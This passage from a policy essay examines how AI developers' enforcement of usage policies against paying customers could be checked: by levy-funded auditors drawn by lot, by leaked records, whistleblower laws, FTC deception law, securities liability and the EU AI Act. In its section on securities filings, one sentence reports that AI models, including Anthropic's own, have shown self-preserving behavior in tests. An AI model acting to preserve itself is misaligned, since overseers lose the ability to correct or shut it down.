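But an enforcement audit mostly needs accountants, investigators and people who can apply a written policy to a case. Firms such as EY, KPMG, FTI and BDO already audit large platforms under European law, and they could hire AI specialists for the technical parts. The draw should exclude any firm that does other work for the developer, and an assignment should last two or three years, since a new auditor may need months to learn the company's systems.

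Random assignment doesn't settle who pays the auditor. Every developer could pay a levy to fund an independent body, which would hire auditors or employ its own. Cost is a weak objection for the largest companies. A levy of 0.1% on Anthropic's revenue for the first nine months of 2026 would have raised about $33 million. At the same rate, a startup with $20 million in revenue would pay $20,000. A flat fee could burden small developers while being negligible for large ones.

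An auditing body funded by a levy may come to see the industry as its client. Its staff may hope for jobs at the companies they examine, and developers that pay most of its budget may lobby to cut it. A levy is still better than a contract that the developer can decline to renew, because no single developer could punish the body for a harsh report. Legislators could protect the body further by fixing the levy for several years at a time.

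A public inspector would have the most direct route to access, because the law could require a developer to open its records and keep them open. But many governments would struggle to hire people who could earn several times as much at a developer. Brundage and colleagues favor private auditors partly to avoid depending entirely on governments for expertise and speed.

I find the political objection more troubling than the one about salaries. A government may be the customer breaking the rules, or a client of a firm like Lark Street. It may also be in a dispute with the developer, as the US Defense Department was with Anthropic in 2026. An inspector who could read any customer's prompts would also have a surveillance tool that Lark Street's clients would want.

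A narrower public role would avoid much of this danger. Private auditors, drawn by lot and paid from a levy, could review the sampled accounts. The inspector could re-check a random fifth of them, using payments, dates and code numbers, and ask to read prompts only where the auditor's verdict looked doubtful. This would closely resemble the system that worked in Gujarat, where private firms took the readings and someone with no stake in the factory's business checked them.

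Developers could try part of this arrangement without waiting for legislation. Several could pay three years of fees in advance into a fund at a university, which would choose the auditors by lot and hire a second team to repeat some of their work. A developer could still refuse to renew, but it would have to do so publicly, and the auditors already at work would still be paid.

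## Evidence from whistleblowers, regulators and courts

Even if a developer refuses an audit, an employee may give the company's records to a reporter or a regulator, and a government agency or a court can demand them.

### What leaked documents can settle

Nobody outside Meta could have found its revenue guardrail by testing. If a tester's scam ad stays online, the tester cannot tell whether Meta's software missed it, rated it only 90% likely to be fraud, or flagged it after the enforcement team had given up all the revenue it was allowed to. Meta's financial statements would not have revealed the guardrail either, because $135 million is a tiny part of its $90 billion in revenue for that half-year.

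Meta warned investors in its Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) filings that its efforts against illicit advertising "adversely affect our revenue" and that the future effect might be material. The filings are quoted in the Reuters articles that the Pulitzer Prizes republished. The warning was true, but investors could not have learned from it about staff's estimate that about a tenth of Meta's revenue came from violating ads, or that the company had limited how much of that revenue staff could remove.

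Stone, Meta's spokesman, said the leaked documents gave "a selective view that distorts Meta's approach to fraud and scams". That is a reasonable worry about any leak. People who leak usually want to prove a point, reporters choose what to quote, and a planning document may record an idea that nobody adopted. The documents also leave out many of the reasons for Meta's decisions, including why it canceled its plan to verify all advertisers. Reuters could not learn what Zuckerberg had said before the China team paused its work.

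Selective disclosure is less of a concern with these documents than it would be with a single memo, because they came from several departments over four years. Some also reflect well on Meta, including goals to cut scam ads by as much as 50% in certain markets and managers congratulating staff on reducing them. Meta has the rest of its records and could have published a corrected projection. Still, the documents are better evidence of what Meta did than of why, and one employee's remark about revenue is weaker evidence than a figure that several teams used.

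Leaks can also start official inquiries. Interaksyon reports that two US senators urged the SEC and the FTC to investigate Meta after the articles appeared, and that the attorney general of the US Virgin Islands cited the articles in a lawsuit.

### Which laws protect an employee who reports

A reviewer at an AI developer might have messages in which a salesperson gets Lark Street's case delayed until the end of the quarter. Sending them to a newspaper would be risky. US trade secrets law gives her immunity if she passes them in confidence to a government official or a lawyer to report a suspected violation of law, but not if she gives them to a reporter.

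A whistleblower's protection from being fired depends on what she reports. None of the main laws protects a report solely because it reveals a broken usage policy.

| Law | Whom it protects | Would it cover a report about Lark Street? |
|---|---|---|
| California's frontier AI law (SB 53) | Employees responsible for handling the risk of critical safety incidents | Probably not |
| California's general whistleblower law | Employees in any job | Yes, if she reasonably believes the developer broke a law, for example by misleading consumers |
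| Sarbanes-Oxley Act (US) | Employees of listed companies, among others | Yes, if she reasonably believes it misled investors |
| EU Whistleblower Directive | Employees, contractors and former staff, among others | Only if the facts suggest a breach of EU law in an area the directive covers |
| AI Whistleblower Protection Act (US bill, as introduced in 2025) | Employees and contractors | Only if the facts suggest a violation of federal law or a substantial and specific danger |

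SB 53, in force since January 2026, was written for AI companies, but its whistleblower protection is narrow. It covers reports that a developer has violated the law itself or that its activities pose a specific and substantial danger arising from a catastrophic risk. A catastrophe means more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, from a single incident. A report that a customer is designing a biological weapon could qualify, but a report that a customer helps police detain activists one at a time almost certainly wouldn't, and a report that a customer is a barred company's subsidiary never would. The law does require the largest developers to give the employees it covers an anonymous way to report internally.

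The older laws are more useful to a whistleblower because they protect reports of ordinary lawbreaking. She would be safer reporting that the developer tells customers it enforces a rule but exempts the highest-paying ones, because that describes a possible violation of consumer law. She would be less safe if she reported the same facts only as a failure by the developer to follow its own policy.

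If the developer has sold shares to the public, a whistleblower can ask whether it misled investors. The SEC pays whistleblowers 10% to 30% of what it collects when their original information leads to penalties above $1 million. Its rules forbid companies to obstruct such reports, including through confidentiality agreements. The FTC, which enforces federal consumer law, has no comparable reward program, and the FTC Act has no section protecting employees who report violations.

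The EU's Whistleblower Directive has covered reports of AI Act breaches since August 2, 2026. It can also protect someone who goes to the press, but usually only after official channels have failed or when the danger is urgent.

### When a usage policy misleads consumers

A company can be acting illegally when it breaks its own rules after telling the public that it follows them, though breaking those rules is not generally illegal in itself. The FTC Act prohibits deceptive business practices. Under the FTC's 1983 policy statement, a practice is deceptive if it is likely to mislead consumers who are acting reasonably and is material, meaning likely to affect what they buy or do. The FTC does not have to show that the company intended to deceive.

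A developer that misses some violators has not necessarily deceived anybody, because no reasonable customer expects perfect detection. The case for deception is much stronger if the developer knows about violators and has decided to keep them as customers. OpenAI's spokesperson said of its rules for API customers that "we monitor and enforce them", which is a claim about current practice. Evidence that a company making such a claim had secretly exempted its 50 largest customers could show the claim to be false. Nothing public shows that OpenAI has done this.

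Regulators have brought cases over similar promises. In 2011 the FTC accused Facebook of charging app developers for a "Verified Apps" badge and falsely claiming to have checked their apps' security. Facebook settled that and other privacy charges, and in 2019 it paid $5 billion to settle claims that it had violated the resulting order. In 2024 the FTC and Los Angeles prosecutors accused NGL, an anonymous messaging app popular with teenagers, of falsely claiming that its AI filtered out cyberbullying. NGL agreed to pay $5 million. Both companies settled, so no court ruled on whether the original accusations were true.

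Courts have also let private plaintiffs pursue claims that companies broke their promises about moderation. Yolo, another anonymous messaging app, told users it would unmask and ban people who sent harassing messages. The family of a teenager who died by suicide alleged that it never did. US law generally shields internet companies from liability for what their users post, but in 2024 the federal appeals court for the western states allowed the family's misrepresentation claims to proceed because they rested on Yolo's own promises. The same court that year let Facebook users sue Meta for breach of contract over scam ads, without deciding whether Meta had broken its contract.

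The FTC accused the dating company Match of using messages from accounts it had already flagged as likely frauds to sell subscriptions, which is close to profiting from prohibited customers. A federal judge dismissed those counts in 2022 under Section 230, which protects online platforms from liability for content their users post. Courts may treat AI developers differently, since the developer's own model writes the answers.

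### "We may suspend your account"

A developer can argue that its usage policy gives it the right to act on violations but doesn't promise that it will. Under Anthropic's revised policy, for example, the company may act if it suspects a violation, so it can also choose not to.

Terms that give a company discretion over enforcement are a good defense to a claim for breach of contract. In *Murphy v. Twitter* (2021), a California appeals court rejected the claims of a writer whom Twitter had banned, partly because its terms let it suspend accounts for any reason or none. A customer who sued over too little enforcement would face the same wording.

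Discretionary wording such as "may" is a weaker defense to a charge of deception, because the FTC considers the overall impression a company gives, including through its advertisements and public statements. Fine print doesn't necessarily correct a misleading headline. Suppose a developer's policy says it "may suspend any customer", but an internal rule forbids staff to suspend anyone who pays more than $1 million a year. The policy gives a false impression despite the word "may". The same wording would be accurate if staff decided each case on its merits, even if they were sometimes lenient.

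Materiality may be the harder element to prove. A parent choosing a chatbot cares whether its maker enforces the age limit, and a business may care whether a supplier protects its data. Some banks would have bought a different model had they known about Lark Street, but the developer's lawyers would argue that most wouldn't have. The activists in the dossiers care most, but they aren't customers and probably never read the policy. Deception law therefore protects people who rely on a developer's promises better than it protects people harmed by the developer's customers.

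The penalty for a first offense may also be small. The FTC usually can't fine a company for deception alone, so it obtains an order and seeks fines if the company violates the order. States, however, can often seek penalties for a first offense.

### What the current investigations and lawsuits cover

None of the open cases against AI developers is mainly about whether they enforce their usage policies. The table lists each case's subject and its reported stage.

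| Matter | Stage | Main subject | Connection to enforcement |
|---|---|---|---|
| FTC demands to Anthropic and OpenAI, October 2026 | Investigation | Safety incidents, safeguards, marketing and privacy | Possible, if "safeguards" includes action against customers |
| Nine states' suits against OpenAI, June and October 2026 | Allegations | Claims that ChatGPT is safe, and children's data | Partial, through age limits |
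| California's suit against OpenAI, November 2026 | Allegations | Safety of model testing | A similar legal argument, but different conduct |
| US Virgin Islands' suit against Meta, December 2025 | Allegations | Profiting from scam ads | Direct, but for advertising |

The FTC sent civil investigative demands to Anthropic and OpenAI on October 14. These are compulsory requests similar to subpoenas (Almazora 2026, *Anthropic IPO filing flags legal risks as Claude advisor offering expands*). *The FTC demanded documents from AI giants over recent safety incidents* (Curi 2026) reports that the agency asked for documents on security incidents, safeguarding practices, marketing and privacy policies, in demands of more than 50 pages each. CBS News reported in *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents* that an FTC spokesperson confirmed the agency was looking into potential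 consumer protection violations.

The FTC had asked about enforcement more directly a year earlier, in September 2025. Its orders required seven companies that offer chatbots to explain, among other things, how they "monitor and enforce compliance with rules, terms of service, or other policies". MLex's *Google, Meta, OpenAI, others hit by US FTC investigative demand over chatbots* lists the recipients, which included OpenAI, xAI and Google's parent but not Anthropic. The orders concerned chatbots' effects on children, so a company could answer fully without discussing firms that buy API access.

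On October 26, the day Anthropic published its plans to sell shares, the FTC demanded testimony from Anthropic executives. Curi (2026) reports in *The FTC is demanding Anthropic execs testify in expanding AI safety probe* that people at other AI companies had received similar demands, but that the agency named only Anthropic. Anthropic had warned investors that it expected disproportionate government scrutiny. A demand for testimony is evidence of what an agency wants to know, and the agency's choice of targets may partly reflect politics.

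Eight states sued OpenAI on October 14, mainly alleging that it made unfounded safety claims (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026, *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI*). Florida had made similar claims in June, when it asked a court to enforce the state's law against deceptive practices (EPIC, 2026, *Florida Sues OpenAI and Sam Altman*). The allegations in the October suits that come closest to usage policy enforcement concern age. OpenAI says ChatGPT is for people aged 13 and over, and the states allege that it collected children's data without properly checking who was a child. OpenAI replied that it has built protections for children into ChatGPT and will keep improving them (Levy, 2026, *Eight states sue OpenAI saying ChatGPT hurt kids and lied to adults*).

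California's argument would be the easiest to adapt to usage policies. The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that OpenAI assured the public it tested experimental models under strict control while it "failed to comply with its own internal policies". Another complaint could make much the same argument against a developer that assured the public it closed violators' accounts while it failed to follow its own policies for doing so.

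The complaint also illustrates how slowly subpoenas can produce evidence. It alleges that OpenAI answered the state's subpoenas with public information, blog posts and redacted copies of a few dozen messages. FTC chairman Andrew Ferguson has tried to discourage such delay, telling MLex that if he already had enough evidence, he would sue without waiting for a company's response (*US FTC's Ferguson warns of consequences if companies ignore subpoenas*).

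The Virgin Islands' suit comes closest to testing whether a company enforces its policies when doing so costs it revenue. It accuses Meta of "knowingly and intentionally" exposing users to fraud and profiting from it, which Meta strongly disputes. If the case reaches discovery, the territory could request the planning files for the guardrail, and a court could see whether the 0.15% figure was a limit or a projection.

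### Liability to investors

Anthropic's estimate of its revenue from prohibited customers became public through securities law. The SEC doesn't check that such figures are right, so the pressure to be accurate comes from legal liability. The cover of the filing carries the standard notice that no regulator has "passed upon the accuracy or adequacy of this prospectus".

Under the Securities Act of 1933, people who bought shares in an offering can sue if the registration statement contained a material falsehood or left out a material fact needed to keep it from being misleading. They don't have to prove that the company meant to mislead them. Directors and the banks that sold the shares can also be liable unless they investigated with reasonable care. For most later statements, investors have to show intent or recklessness, so companies, directors and banks have an unusually strong legal incentive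 to make sure the figures in an offering are accurate.

An estimate is harder to challenge than a statement of fact. In *Omnicare* (2015), the Supreme Court held that an opinion in a registration statement can mislead if the company doesn't believe it, or if the registration statement omits facts about the opinion's basis that a reasonable investor would expect. A developer that reported an estimate of 5% to 7% would be exposed to liability if its staff had told it that they found only a third of violating revenue and it didn't disclose this. It would face much less risk if the estimate were an honest mistake.

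Investors can also compare versions of a filing. A company can first send the SEC confidential drafts, as Anthropic began doing in June 2026. The company must publish every draft at least 15 days before it starts presenting the offering to investors, according to AllMind's *Anthropic IPO Preview*. Van Ess compared seven versions of Anthropic's filing to find warnings that had changed from "may" to "have".

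Some of those changes are innocent. In the draft of October 9, Anthropic wrote that it "may receive" an FTC demand, which was accurate because the FTC didn't send the demand until October 14. In the public version, Anthropic wrote that it had received one. New events alone can't explain another change. In the draft, Anthropic warned that models "may exhibit" self-preserving behavior, while in the public version it acknowledged that models, "including our own", had done so. Anthropic had published tests in 2025 that showed this behavior.

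The same method would work for revenue from violating customers. A reader could find the first draft that contains the estimate and check whether the range or the definition of a violating customer later changed. The SEC also publishes its correspondence with a company, no sooner than 20 business days after an offering takes effect, and those letters may show whether its staff asked for the estimate. Later amendments can also disclose new risks. Rijo found that Anthropic's first amendment added a warning that the company might "imminently" meet a threshold in its own safety policy.

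Securities law has two large gaps as a check on whether developers enforce their usage policies. A private developer that hasn't offered shares to the public doesn't file the disclosures that public companies do. The law also protects investors, so a company could disclose that it earns a tenth of its revenue from customers its policy prohibits, and keep them all, without being liable to shareholders for misleading them.

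### The European Commission's powers

Since August 2, 2026, the European Commission has been able to enforce the AI Act's rules on general-purpose models, which include the models behind Claude and ChatGPT. It can demand documents, evaluate a model itself, require a developer to reduce serious risks, and restrict or recall a model. It can also fine a developer up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

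The EU AI Act requires developers of general-purpose models only to include their acceptable use policies in the technical documentation they keep for regulators and in the information they give to companies that build on their models. None of its provisions on these models requires developers to apply those policies equally to all customers. The Digital Services Act does require diligent and objective enforcement of terms, but that duty probably doesn't extend to customers who buy API access.

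The Commission has an indirect route to enforcement records for the most capable models. Developers of these models must assess and reduce "systemic" risks. The accompanying code of practice, which Anthropic, Google and OpenAI have signed, lists monitoring inputs and outputs and restricting access to vetted users as examples of how to do so. A developer that relied on account bans to stop people from using its model for cyberattacks might have to show the Commission that the bans work. The Commission could then ask for enforcement records on customers who write malware. It would have more trouble justifying a request about Lark Street, and almost no basis for asking about a barred company's invoice templates.

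Even the maximum fine may be too small to make a developer enforce its policies. The maximum is 3% of turnover, less than the 5% to 7% of revenue that Anthropic attributed to prohibited customers, and the law uses the previous year's turnover, which is much lower for a company growing as quickly as Anthropic. But the profit from those customers is smaller than the revenue, and losing access to the European market would cost far more than a fine.

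### Will developers promise less?

A company that can be sued for breaking a promise may stop making promises. Suppose a developer gains $5 million a year in business by announcing that it closes violators' accounts within 30 days. If keeping this promise costs $2 million, the developer should keep it. If it costs $8 million, a developer that cares only about money will make the promise and break it if it faces no liability, but will delete it if it expects to be sued. The public loses little from the deletion, because the promise was false.

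The harm comes from developers that would have kept the promise 95% of the time but delete it because they fear being sued over the other 5%. Their customers lose a mostly reliable commitment, and outsiders can no longer check the developer against it. Fear of lawsuits could explain the vaguer wording that some developers have adopted in their safety frameworks, but so could ordinary caution.

Lawmakers can reduce this loss by punishing dishonesty but not honest mistakes. SB 53 forbids the largest developers from making materially false statements about whether they follow their safety frameworks, but exempts statements that were reasonable and made in good faith. Under a similar rule for usage policies, developers could miss some violators or enforce slowly in some weeks without being punished, but they could not secretly exempt large customers.

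Another approach is to require companies to publish a policy, so they can't avoid liability by having none. Since 2004, California has required commercial websites that collect residents' personal data to post a privacy policy and follow it. But a company can still write a very permissive one, and many have. Requiring enforcement reports may also conflict with the First Amendment. In 2024 a federal appeals court held that California had probably violated it by making social media companies report how they define and moderate categories such as hate speech. A law that required companies to report only delays, payments and account closures might be more likely to survive a challenge, because it wouldn't make them explain their views on controversial speech.

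Large customers can seek evidence through their contracts without waiting for whistleblowers, regulators or courts. A bank that spends $10 million a year on a model can ask for a contract that requires the developer to report each quarter how quickly it closed violators' accounts, with separate figures for large and small accounts. If the developer refuses, the bank can take that into account before signing.
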